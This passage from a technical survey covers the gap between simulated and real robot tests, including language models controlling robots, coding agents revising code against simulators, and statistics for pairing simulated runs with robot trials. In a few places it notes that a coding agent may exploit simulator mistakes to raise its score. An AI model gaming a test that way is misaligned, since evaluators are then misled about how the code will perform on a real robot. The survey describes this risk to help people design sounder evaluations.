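Engineers can remove some effects from the list by using parts of the real robot in the simulated test. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the robot's actual control software against simulated sensors and motors. Hardware-in-the-loop testing also uses some of the robot's electronics, while the surroundings remain simulated.

Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues (2026) describe a system for drones in *aerial-autonomy-stack*. They argue that the sim-to-real gap is partly "a failure of integration", because much goes wrong where separate pieces of software and hardware meet. In their software-in-the-loop tests, the simulator sends readings to PX4 or ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots, which keep a drone stable and carry out commands such as "climb to 40 m". The program under test receives simulated video through the same kind of encoded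 stream that a real camera would supply.

A test like this can catch incompatible software versions, unsynchronised clocks and commands in the wrong format. It can also catch violations of rules that a simplified simulator wouldn't enforce. PX4, for example, stops accepting outside control if commands arrive less often than about twice a second. A program that pauses for three seconds to analyse an image might work perfectly on an idealised simulated drone but lose control of one running PX4.

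Software-in-the-loop testing usually runs on a powerful desktop computer, so it doesn't reproduce the delay on the drone's much smaller computer. For their hardware-in-the-loop tests, Panerati and colleagues run the program on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer that drones can carry, while a desktop computer simulates the flight and streams the camera images to it. This setup tests whether the image-recognition model fits in the Jetson's memory and whether the Jetson slows down as it gets hot. They can also replace the cable between simulated drones with real radios, which exposes the programs to lost messages and irregular delays.

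The default settings still make the computing easier than it would be in flight. To save time, the simulated camera produces 320 × 240 images eight times a second, while the real camera in the set-up produces 1,280 × 720 images 60 times a second, or 90 times as many pixels per second. An evaluator who wants to measure delay should raise the simulated camera's settings to match the real one's. Hardware-in-the-loop tests also have to run in real time, because a delay measured against an accelerated clock is of little use. Software-only tests with the same system can run about 20 times faster.

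Neither method adds physics that the simulator lacks. The air, the floor and the camera images are still simulated, so a reflection that the simulator doesn't draw will be missing from the images the Jetson receives. Panerati and colleagues measured how fast their simulations ran and left outdoor flights for later work. Their argument about integration is convincing, but they haven't measured how much these tests improve forecasts of real flights.

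### Pausing the simulator while the model thinks

The delay in computing matters far more when a language model controls the robot itself. Berman and colleagues tested twelve models with four control interfaces:

- In direct control, the model chose each low-level action, such as the force from a motor.
- In programmatic control, it wrote a Python controller.
- In policy control, it gave high-level orders to a neural policy that someone else had trained.
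- In reinforcement learning supervision, it trained a policy of its own, which learned by trial and error from rewards that the model defined.

In one study, a model's score depended as much on the robot and the interface as on the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote controllers that balanced a simulated four-legged robot about as well as those from the best Claude models, but both models did far worse than the best Claude models when they had to set the motors directly. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The best model completed 5.5% of tasks when it directly controlled a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. Every model did much better when it supervised a trained policy, but still worse than the policy did alone.

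Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while waiting for each reply in their tests of legged robots. They estimate that real-time control would need about 83 commands a second, but that models replying without extended reasoning produce only 0.2 to 0.4, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

If a robot balances like an upright pole with its weight 30 cm above the ground, any lean doubles about every 0.12 seconds. At 83 commands a second, the lean grows by only 7% between corrections. During a 2.5-second wait for the model's reply, it would double about 20 times, so the robot would fall long before the reply arrived. The pause removes this problem, so Berman and colleagues present their direct-control scores as an approximate upper bound.

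The pause changes very little for written code. Berman and colleagues also paused the simulator while the model wrote its controller, but a physical robot can wait while its code is written too. Once the controller starts, the model's speed no longer matters, and an ordinary Python function can often compute a command in well under 12 milliseconds. Pausing the simulator therefore favors direct control when the two interfaces are compared. Without the pause, direct control's scores on the legged robots would collapse, while the scores for written code should stay about the same.

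Simulated tests do not penalize slow AI-written code if the simulator waits for each call to the code to finish. A controller that takes 30 milliseconds to process a camera image would then pass in simulation but be too slow for a robot that needs a command every 12 milliseconds. An evaluator can check for this by timing every call on the robot's own computer. The slowest calls matter more than the average, because a single long delay can make a robot fall.

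Newer models have made Berman and colleagues' direct-control scores for the arm out of date. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites later tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the best trained robot policies at handling objects. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026), an analysis of robot-control benchmarks, ranks language models first and second in its index.

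Delay is still a problem for these models. In Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026), Astra controlled a physical two-armed robot from camera images. It succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software, but the set-up had to be adjusted for latency. An attempt to have Astra control a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second lasted five seconds because the model was too slow, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

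### How small tools change the score

Berman and colleagues also gave the models simple aids. In the kitchen tasks, the model could place a cursor anywhere in the gripper camera's image to get the name and distance of the object there. This raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models in the study, from 6% to 32% on ten tasks. In the navigation tasks, a "compass" that reported the robot's heading in degrees improved every model's score. More elaborate aids often helped less. Colouring the image by depth made little difference, and a camera view from behind the robot raised Mythos Preview's navigation score by 10.7 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

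They conclude that the models mainly lacked a sense of where things were and which way the robot was facing. The gains also show how much a simulator can help, because it has the exact heading, the name of every object and the distance to it, and can answer such queries perfectly. A physical robot has to estimate all of these. Steel and motors disturb a magnetic compass indoors, and a heading calculated from a gyroscope drifts. A heading error of 10° over 7.6 m puts the robot 1.3 m to one side, enough to miss a target that it has to approach within 1 m.

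A test with such a tool is a fair forecast only if the robot will have an equally good one. Otherwise, the evaluator should add realistic errors to the tool's answers as well as to the sensors. Leaving out a tool that the real robot has makes the test too hard. Writing about trained policies, Berman and colleagues make the related point that testing a model alone underestimates what it can do with a competent controller, and that walking controllers for four-legged robots are widely available.

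### What happened on the physical robot

Berman and colleagues did their physical runs on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The models steered it from camera images, so these runs tested perception and navigation more than written code. In one task, the robot started about 7.6 m from an overturned table marked with a large blue X. It faced away from the table and had to walk to within 1 m of it.

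Some failures were the same in the physical and simulated versions of the task. The most common in both was stopping too far from the table. With older models, the robot also failed to line up with the table and walked past it, sometimes while reporting that it was getting closer.

The robot charged at the glass door, as mentioned earlier, because the model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mistook the table's reflection for the table. The image contained few clues to the mistake, because a capital X looks the same in a mirror and a reflection grows as the robot approaches, just as a real table would. A program could have caught the error by placing the target on a map and detecting that it lay on the far side of a door. To test for this in software, an evaluator would need a simulator that draws reflections and a room with glass in the right place.

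One of the aids also led to a collision. Berman and colleagues had drawn a crosshair in the centre of the camera image, and Opus 4.6 used it to straighten the robot's path along a hallway. But when a small trash can appeared to the left of the crosshair, the model treated the way as clear. The crosshair marks a single line of sight and the robot's body is wider than that, so the can was still in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

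They also asked models to take the robot once around the office hallways using only its camera. Every model failed, no matter what help it got. Some walked the robot past the opening to the next corridor without recognising it. Others began a turn, wrongly judged that the robot was already well into the new corridor, and turned again. Many ended up taking the robot back the way it came.

Berman and colleagues say their physical runs generally agreed with their simulations, where models also struggled to keep track of their position. This is a reasonable description of the kinds of failure. But they could do only a few physical runs and don't report success rates for matching physical and simulated trials, so the results can't show how closely a simulated score predicts success on the Go2.

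### Connecting to the robot

A simulated test usually begins with working sensors and a documented list of commands. On a physical robot, somebody has to set these up, and in 2025 this was the hardest part for some people. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of four employees without much robotics experience spent a day programming four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude.

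The team without Claude believed incorrect information online and rejected the easiest way to connect to the robot. They struggled for a long time before the organisers gave them a hint. One member of that team took until near the end of the day to get data from the lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Claude's biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. However, Claude Opus 4.1 also got stuck on connecting to the robot when Anthropic had it try the tasks alone beforehand.

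The physical set-up caused other problems that a simulator might have hidden. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at 1 m/s for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than 5 m away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. The same team's program for tracking the robot's position was almost correct but had its coordinates flipped, and the team spent time on a different approach before going back to fix it. A simulator with one consistent coordinate system doesn't test for this error.

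By June 2026, connecting to the robot was no longer much of an obstacle. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved commands. The table shows the total time for the four tasks that both human teams had completed.

| Who did the work | Time |
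|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

So a simulated test that skips this work is less misleading than it was in 2025, at least for a popular robot with plenty of online documentation. The same may become true of other equipment. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory devices. The company says it cuts integration time from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

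Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball, ready to push it back, but controlled the pushes poorly. A light ball rolls differently after each touch, so the program has to detect where it has gone and adjust the next push. The robot was capable of the task, since people managed it with a handheld controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it autonomously. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that Claude could also succeed with more time and better supporting software.

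This failure shows that success at connecting, detecting the ball and walking to it is weak evidence of success at pushing it. It doesn't measure a sim-to-real gap, because nobody ran the same program on a simulated ball.

### How code comes to fit the simulator

Another problem in the 2025 experiment involved vision rather than mechanics. The team with Claude had a green ball, so it trained a detector to find green balls. The detector worked in the conditions where the team developed and tested it, but at first the robot couldn't find the ball on green artificial grass.

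A coding agent can revise its program against a simulator hundreds of times. It keeps the changes that raise the score, whether they improve the program in general or only suit that test. Some of the improvement in score may also be luck. Suppose an agent writes ten docking programs that would each succeed half the time in the long run, and tries each in 20 simulated runs. The standard error for each success rate is 11 percentage points, and the best of ten results is typically about 1.5 standard errors above the average. The best program will therefore appear to succeed about 67% of the time.

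Running the winner again with new random errors removes this illusion, but not any dependence on the simulator's physics. The late-braking program from the start of this section will keep succeeding as long as the simulated floor grips well. Programs and policies can also exploit mistakes in the simulator, as when a navigation simulator lets a robot slide along a wall it has hit.

On Berman and colleagues' simplest control tasks, older and newer Claude models did about equally well on the first attempt, with Mythos Preview a partial exception. Most of the newer models' improvement came on later attempts, when they could learn from earlier failures. In the balancing tests, the simulator returned the robot to its starting state after each attempt, and only a few models ever balanced it robustly the first time. When the four-legged robot's starting positions included lying on its back, Opus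 4.6 never got it to stand.

A score from the tenth attempt under fixed conditions is a poor forecast of a first attempt under new ones, although an agent with access to a real robot would learn from failure there too. In another task from Berman and colleagues, the model had to plan a walk down an L-shaped hallway from a map, without a camera. A few practice runs on the same course helped every model. On a harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs. They conclude that the models were learning a specific sequence of moves rather than a general ability to plan. Having the models practise on one easy course and then walk a different one would test this more directly.

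Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) separates practice from testing in this way. For each of ten tasks, a model controls a simulated humanoid through five practice episodes, each in a new scene, and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It is then tested in ten unseen scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details, starting each with a fresh copy of its files. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded fully in 61 of 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Success varied greatly by task. Astra was perfect on the toy piano task, but all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

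These held-out conditions, which the model doesn't meet during practice, prevent it from memorising one room. They come from the same simulator, though, so code that relies on the simulator's version of friction can still do well. An evaluator can also hold back different physics. For the docking cart, that could mean a slippery floor, slower motors and an extra 50 milliseconds of delay, or running the same program in a second simulator that computes contact differently. A large drop in the score would suggest that the program depends on details of the first simulator. If the agent sees these results and then revises its code, the new conditions become part of its practice.

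Extra attempts alone can raise the best score, so an evaluator who reports only the best run should at least give the number of attempts. The average score over new runs is a better forecast for someone who will install the program and leave it running.

The 2025 workshop paper *Impact of LLM-Assisted Coding in Creativity and Robustness of Robot Controllers*, by Baldini, Braccini and Roli, tested whether help from a language model makes robot code less robust to new conditions. Thirteen students at the University of Bologna had three hours to program a simulated wheeled robot to find a black line and follow it quickly. Seven used Microsoft's Copilot and six worked without a language model. All could practise on three paths (a figure eight, a heart and a hexagon). The researchers then ran each program 100 times on each of those paths and on two new ones, first with the original noise and then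 with five times as much.

On the practice paths, the group without Copilot did better on average, but the best programs came from the Copilot group. That lead disappeared on the two new paths. With five times the noise, the Copilot group's performance fell sharply, while the other group's stayed fairly stable. Programs in the Copilot group were also more alike. Baldini and colleagues suggest that the model's training data may have included few examples of robust robot software, since much of the code online consists of simple simulator demonstrations.

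The evidence for a general effect is weak. The study's 13,000 simulated runs come from only 13 programs, and a few students in each group never got a good controller working. One or two unusually good or bad programmers could have changed the result. All the testing was in simulation, with extra noise used in place of a real robot, so the tests measured robustness to noise and new paths but not to the physical effects in the table above.

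The students also used Copilot through a web page, in May 2025, and it could read their code but not run it. A current coding agent can test its program on paths it makes up, with extra noise, before submitting it, and might avoid the problem. To find out, an evaluator could repeat the experiment with many programs from each of several agents, keeping the new paths and the higher noise hidden until the code is final.

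## Measuring how well simulator scores agree with robot results

An evaluator who knows what a simulator leaves out can tell where to expect trouble, but needs paired trials, in simulation and on the robot, to find out how much. There are several ways to measure how well the two sets of results agree, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on another.

### Five measures of agreement

In the invented docking example, model A's code scored 92% in the simulator and 58% on the robot, model B's scored 81% and 44%, the engineers' scored 75% and 50%, and model C's scored 66% and 23%.

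| Measure | Docking example | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.88 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 0.80 | 1 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 3 points | 0 |
| Signed bias | −35 points | 0 |

Pearson correlation is high when the programs lie close to a rising straight line on a plot of robot scores against simulator scores. If *s* is a program's simulator score minus the average simulator score, and *r* is the same for the robot, the correlation is

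sum of (*s* × *r*) / √(sum of *s*² × sum of *r*²)

Subtracting the averages removes any constant error, so the correlation would still be 0.88 if every program did another 20 points worse on the robot. The correlation also depends on how much the programs differ. Without model C, the weakest model, it drops to 0.70, although the simulator is the same.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's version, replaces each score with its position in the order and then applies the same formula. It therefore ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Here model B scores higher than the engineers' program in the simulator but lower on the robot. The rank correlation would be 0.80 whether those two programs were 6 points apart on the robot or 30.

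Mean maximum rank violation does count the size of such mistakes. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it because a swap between two nearly equal policies is often just noise in the robot trials. For each program, the evaluator looks at the pairs it forms with other programs, takes the largest difference in robot score among those the simulator orders wrongly, and then averages these differences over all the programs. Model B and the engineers' program each get 6 points, and models A and C get 0, so the average is 3 points (papers write this as 0.03). A low value may only mean that the programs perform similarly, though. If they all score between 50% and 55% on the robot, the measure can't exceed 5 points even when the simulator reverses the order completely.

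Unlike these measures, signed bias reveals the main problem in the docking example, which is that the simulator is far too lenient. Signed bias is the average of robot score minus simulator score, so a negative value means that the simulator makes the task too easy. It can miss errors that cancel out, such as +20 points for one program and −20 for another.

The fifth measure, trial-by-trial agreement, compares single runs that start from the same position. For example, the simulator and the robot might have the same outcome in 36 of 40 pairs. This is the most demanding comparison, and even a perfect simulator can do badly on it. If chance alone decides each run and the program succeeds 60% of the time, two independent runs have the same outcome only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Two runs on the same robot would agree no more often than that, so it makes sense to repeat some robot trials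 and measure how often their outcomes match.

Luck affects the other measures too. Suppose two policies each succeed about half the time, and their true success rates differ by 10 percentage points. With 20 robot trials each, the robot results will rank them in the wrong order about one time in four, and the evaluator may blame the simulator. The number of policies matters even more. For a correlation of 0.88 from four programs, the usual approximate 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to almost 1.

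### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, checked whether Habitat, the simulator behind a 2019 navigation contest, predicted results on a physical robot. They trained nine neural policies in simulation to reach a given point indoors. They then tested each policy on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles, and in simulation using a 3D scan of the same room. Each policy had 45 runs on the robot and 45 in the simulator, from three layouts, five routes and three repeats. The robot runs took about 40 hours in total, and the simulated ones less than a minute.

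With the contest's settings, the correlation between success rates in simulation and on the robot was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but success on the robot varied widely. The correlation was higher, at 0.60, for a score that also rewards short routes, but the simulator still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real LoCoBot stops when it touches a wall. Kadian and colleagues therefore tried the simulator with sliding on and off, at eleven levels of injected motor noise. With sliding off and no noise, the correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five.

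Fixing one error in the collision physics greatly improved the agreement between simulator scores and robot results, and agreement was then highest with no added noise. This is surprising because the noise model came from motion-capture measurements of how this kind of robot moves. Kadian and colleagues suggest that the model may not have matched the conditions in their room.

Signed bias, calculated from the published route scores on a scale from 0 to 1, was −0.10 with the contest's settings and +0.05 with the new ones, so the simulator went from too lenient to slightly too harsh.

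The figure of 0.84 probably overstates the agreement somewhat, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and robot runs that they then used to report it. Even before allowing for that choice, the approximate 95% interval around 0.84 with nine policies is 0.4 to 0.97. Testing the retuned simulator with new policies in a different room would have been fairer.

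A later study, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), had similar findings. It compared simulated and real results on four tasks for robot arms and hands. Scores on a general-purpose benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with the robot results, so higher scores in simulation tended to go with worse results on the robot. In simulations built to match the real set-up, the correlation was 0.895.

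### Simulated scenes for robot arms

Handling objects is harder to simulate than driving around them, because the robot keeps changing the scene and small differences in contact can decide the outcome. Li, Hsu and colleagues argued that a simulator can still be used to compare policies without copying the real scene exactly, as long as it is realistic enough for better policies to score higher. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two widely used robot arms. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated arm, and adjusted the arm's stiffness and damping until recorded commands reproduced the recorded motion. Over about 1,500 runs, simulated and real scores correlated strongly, though the team aimed to predict which policy is better, not how often it succeeds.

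SIMPLER has quickly become dated, because a pasted background only works for a fixed camera and most newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. It also covers few scenes. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that every policy it compared scored much higher on SIMPLER's four scenes than on 70 scenes generated from the same collection of robot videos. This shows how much a score can depend on which scenes the designers chose. It doesn't prove SIMPLER wrong about its own four scenes, since nobody ran a robot in the other 70.

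In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) solved the camera problem by reconstructing the whole scene in 3D. A user films a room for a few minutes, and software turns the film into many tiny coloured discs that a computer can draw from any angle. A physics engine simulates the contacts. They built copies of six real scenes at two universities and tested variants of four published policies, with 20 robot runs and 50 simulated runs per policy in each scene. They scored progress through the steps of a task as well as complete success. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. This is some of the best evidence that a simulator can rank policies within a single room.

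Without further training, the policies' simulated scores agreed too poorly with the robot results to rank the policies. Jain and colleagues therefore trained them for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data to adapt them to simulated images. The simulated data came from scenes and tasks that weren't in the test, so the policies weren't trained on the test itself. Still, an evaluator who wants to test a policy without changing it can't use this method.

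Jain and colleagues also investigated why the extra training was necessary by mixing real and simulated parts within a single run. The policy's performance didn't drop when it received real camera images but its arm followed simulated motion. It fell by about 25% across three tasks when the images were simulated and the motion was real. For this policy, on simple tasks with rigid objects, the simulated images caused the drop, and the simulated physics was accurate enough.

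They compared their method with LIBERO, a popular benchmark made entirely in software, after training the policies on LIBERO's own data. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, but their performance on the robot ranged from poor to very good. No correction can recover a ranking from scores that are almost identical, so a test on which every model does well can't be used to compare them, however realistic it is.

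### Large studies with small robot checks

A benchmark can include many simulated runs and still have little evidence that its scores agree with robot results. For *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) built 120 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, and ran each policy ten times on every task. They checked the results against RoboArena, where people in different laboratories run policies on physical arms and compare them. RoboArena scores policies with Elo ratings, which are also used to rate chess players.

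Only four policies had scores on both RoboLab and RoboArena. Both benchmarks ranked them in the same order, giving a rank correlation of 1.00, while the Pearson correlation was 0.68. Yang and colleagues consider the rank correlation more useful here because Elo ratings don't rise linearly with success rate. That is reasonable, but a random order of four policies would match perfectly one time in 24. The bottom two policies were also close in simulation, at 5.0% and 3.4%, only about two standard errors apart. Because the real tasks weren't copies of the simulated ones and Elo ratings aren't percentages, nobody can calculate a signed bias or compare single trials. The result is consistent with the claim that RoboLab ranks policies correctly, but it isn't strong evidence for it.

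Jangir and colleagues collected 8,749 human judgements of which of two policies did better in videos of simulated runs. The resulting ranking of six policies exactly matched that of an automatic grader, which also judged videos of simulated runs. This agreement shows that the grading is sound, but not that a robot would behave the same way. Their check on a physical robot covered three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on the robot, and the third failed in both. They correctly point out that recreating dozens of filmed scenes closely enough for a proper comparison would be very difficult, so it remains unknown whether simulator scores match robot results for most of their scenes.

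### Simulators that generate video

Some newer simulators are video models, which do not calculate forces. They take the first camera images and the robot's planned movements and generate the images that should follow. The policy reacts to the generated images, and its next movements go back into the video model. At the end, a person watches the video and decides whether the task succeeded.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the company's Veo 2 video model in this way for a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of their policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and the whole project involved more than 1,600 robot trials. The video model ranked the policies accurately, and its scores correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones. However, its predicted success rates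 were consistently too low, unlike in the docking example, where the simulator was too lenient.

The video model also predicted that unfamiliar toys lying nearby would hurt one policy least, a new tablecloth more, and a new object to pick up most. Robot trials in matching scenes largely confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.86. When the object was new, all the policies did so badly that they were hard to tell apart. LIBERO has the same problem at the top of the scale.

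Some video models are not good enough to rank policies reliably. Jain and colleagues tested an open one, Ctrl-World, which often generated false details when the robot touched an object. Its mean maximum rank violation was 0.22, meaning it typically misordered a policy with another whose score on the robot differed by 22 points. The Gemini Robotics Team had a stronger base model and tested closely related versions of a single policy on one type of robot, which may also have made the results easier to predict.

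### Drone programs in simulation and in flight

All of the results so far come from neural policies. A 2022 drone competition compared programs that people wrote. Teams submitted code to fly a very small drone through a series of gates without hitting anything. *Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports how the top three teams did at four simulated levels and on the real drone. Level 0 had no uncertainty, level 1 varied the drone's mass and inertia, and the higher levels also varied the positions of the gates and obstacles. The table shows each team's place for safe and fast flying.

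| Team | Levels 0 and 1 | Levels 2 and 3 | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| USTC | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Ekuflie | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| H2 | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

At every level, the rank correlation between simulation and flight was −0.5. A random order of three teams gives that value one time in three, so it means little. The reasons the ranking changed are more informative. The simulator paused until each program finished its calculations, however long they took. Ekuflie's program kept improving its planned path between steps, which worked very well in simulation. On the real drone, it ran out of time and fell back on a more cautious plan. USTC's program also couldn't keep up and lagged a few seconds behind its simulated flight. The organisers had measured computing time and issued warnings, but set no limit. The randomness added at the harder levels would not have exposed this timing problem.

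Ekuflie also had the smallest difference between its simulated and real flight paths, about 20 cm in each horizontal direction and 7 cm in height. But it was slow, taking around 21 seconds when H2 took 11. So a simulator can predict a program's path well and still fail to predict which program will win.

Teetaert and colleagues used the same system in a course at the University of Toronto, with better results. Eight student teams spent two weeks developing path-planning programs in simulation, and all of them completed the course with the real drone. When the researchers flew five of the programs repeatedly, the real path differed from the simulated one by about 9 cm on average. But the gap grew as the students tried to go faster, and the drone crashed on some aggressive paths that had passed in simulation. The simulator was accurate for moderate flying, but competition pushed the students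 to fly more aggressively. A coding agent that keeps revising its program for a better lap time would be under the same pressure.

In *AvoidBench*, Yu, De Croon and De Wagter (2023) compared two conventional planners and a neural network that steer a drone around obstacles. They flew 20 trials on each of three real courses and compared the results with those from simulated courses of similar difficulty, measured by how far a drone could fly in a straight line before hitting something. Success rates were always higher in simulation.

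Part of that difference may come from flight length. A drone with a 95% chance of getting through each 10 metres has only an 81% chance of completing a 40-metre course. After Yu and colleagues adjusted for distance, the simulated and real results were close except on the easiest course. An evaluator who compares runs of different lengths can therefore find a sim-to-real gap where there isn't one, or miss one that exists.

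### Why written code may be different

A few teams have also tested AI-written programs both in simulation and on physical robots, but there are far more results for trained policies. The correlations found for trained policies may not hold for AI-written code, since there are reasons to expect both higher and lower values.

Written code may transfer better when it doesn't depend on images. Jain and colleagues traced most of their gap between simulation and reality to simulated images, which a docking program that relies only on a laser distance sensor doesn't use. But a program that calls a neural network to find objects has the same weakness as a policy, and may need the same kind of extra training before a simulated test of it is informative.

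A bigger worry is that a coding agent may exploit the simulator's mistakes. The policies in SIMPLER, PolaRiS and RoboLab had little or no chance to discover such mistakes, because they learned from recordings of real robots and any simulated training they received came from other scenes. An agent that revises its program after every simulated run is much more like the policies that learned to slide along walls, for which the correlation was 0.18 until someone found the fault. A high correlation for policies trained on real data therefore doesn't guarantee a high correlation for code developed inside the same simulator.

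Code can also have a sharp limit between success and failure. The docking cart from the previous section stops in 8.5 cm on the simulated floor and 12.7 cm on the real one. A program that always brakes 10 cm from the dock and one that always brakes at 13 cm will both succeed every time in simulation, so they get the same score. On the robot, the 13 cm program will still succeed every time, but the 10 cm program will always fail. Trained policies can have sharp limits too, but a fixed number in code is an easy way to create one.

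Finally, the policies in these studies ranged from weak to strong, which raises the correlation between simulator scores and robot results. Programs from this year's leading models may be much closer in performance, and the correlation for the same simulator would then be lower, as it was in the docking example without model C.

### Correcting a simulated score with a few robot trials

If evaluators can't rely on agreement measured in other studies, they have to measure it for the programs they are testing. Robot trials are expensive, but evaluators can use a small number of trials run both in simulation and on the robot to correct the results of a large number run only in simulation.

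Suppose a docking program succeeds in 70% of 2,000 simulated runs. The evaluator then picks 40 more starting positions at random and runs the program from each one both in the simulator and on the robot. The simulator records 28 successes and the robot 24. The corrected estimate is

success rate in the 2,000 simulated runs + average of (robot result − simulated result) in the paired trials

which is 70% + (24 − 28)/40 = 60%.

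Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and developed it for cases where a computer model can label a huge amount of data but people can check only a few of the labels. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots. The simulator can be badly biased without distorting the estimate, because the method uses the paired trials to measure the bias and remove it.

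In this example, 24 successes in 40 robot trials also give 60% without any simulation. What the simulated runs may add is precision, and that depends on trial-by-trial agreement. The standard error is

√(variance of simulated results / 2,000 + variance of the differences / 40)

The first variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each difference is −1 if only the simulated run succeeded, +1 if only the robot run did, and 0 if the two agreed. The variance of the differences is the share of pairs that disagree minus the square of the average difference, here 0.1² = 0.01.

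| 40 paired trials | Pairs that disagree | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the simulator succeeded in 4, only the robot in 0 | 10% | 4.9 points |
| Only the simulator succeeded in 8, only the robot in 4 | 30% | 8.6 points |
| Robot results alone, ignoring the simulator | – | 7.7 points |

The signed bias is −10 points in both of the first two rows, but the simulated results improve the estimate only in the first. In that row, the 40 paired trials give an estimate about as precise as 100 robot trials alone would. In the second row, adding the simulated results makes the estimate less precise than ignoring them. Simulated results improve precision in this example only if fewer than about 10 of the 40 pairs disagree.

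Running more simulations would barely reduce the standard error. Going from 2,000 simulated runs to 200,000 would lower it in the first row only from 4.9 points to 4.7, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs.

An evaluator can reduce the penalty in the second row by giving the simulator less weight, a technique called control variates. With the best weight, the standard error would be about 7.2 points, slightly lower than with the robot trials alone. But the evaluator must estimate that weight from the same 40 pairs. Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from this method could miss the true value more often than they should, so the team uses a more cautious calculation that remains valid with few trials.

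### What this saved on a real robot

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a robot arm, about 120 physical objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and 3D models of the same objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a good grasp. They used two policies. One was trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy, which they trained further on seven objects. All three tests used 60 paired results.

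| Test | Average on robot | Average in simulator | Correlation within pairs | Variance of robot scores | Variance of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

The simulated runs reduced the number of robot trials needed by more than 25% in the first test and more than 20% in the second, but not at all in the third. In the third test, the simulator's average was only 5 points from the robot's, but π0 succeeded nearly every time, so there was very little variation to predict, and the simulator's occasional failures didn't coincide with the robot's. The last two columns show that simulation can help only when the differences between simulator and robot scores vary less than the robot scores do.

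These savings are much smaller than in the docking example, where 40 pairs were as informative as 100 trials, because the agreement within pairs was weaker and the cautious intervals lost some precision. Even this level of agreement took extra steps. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and on the robot. For each robot trial, they also averaged 20 simulated runs that started within a 2 cm square around the real position, which reduced the effect of any single lucky or unlucky run.

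The method requires the paired trials to be a fair sample of the conditions in the large simulated set. If the evaluator tests the easy starting positions on the robot and the hard ones only in simulation, the correction will be wrong. Badithela and colleagues couldn't fully meet this condition. Their extra simulated objects came from a digital library of about 2,100 items that they did not physically have, so they had to assume these resembled the 120 objects on the bench.

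The correction also applies to only one program, because the gap differs from program to program. If a coding agent revises its code after seeing the paired results, the evaluator needs new pairs.

### How many robot trials to run

An evaluator can use the same formulas to work out how many trials are needed. The next table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for a program that succeeds 60% of the time on the robot and in 70% of 2,000 simulated runs.

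| Robot trials | Robot results alone | With simulation, 10% of pairs disagree | With simulation, 30% of pairs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| 40 | 15 | 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
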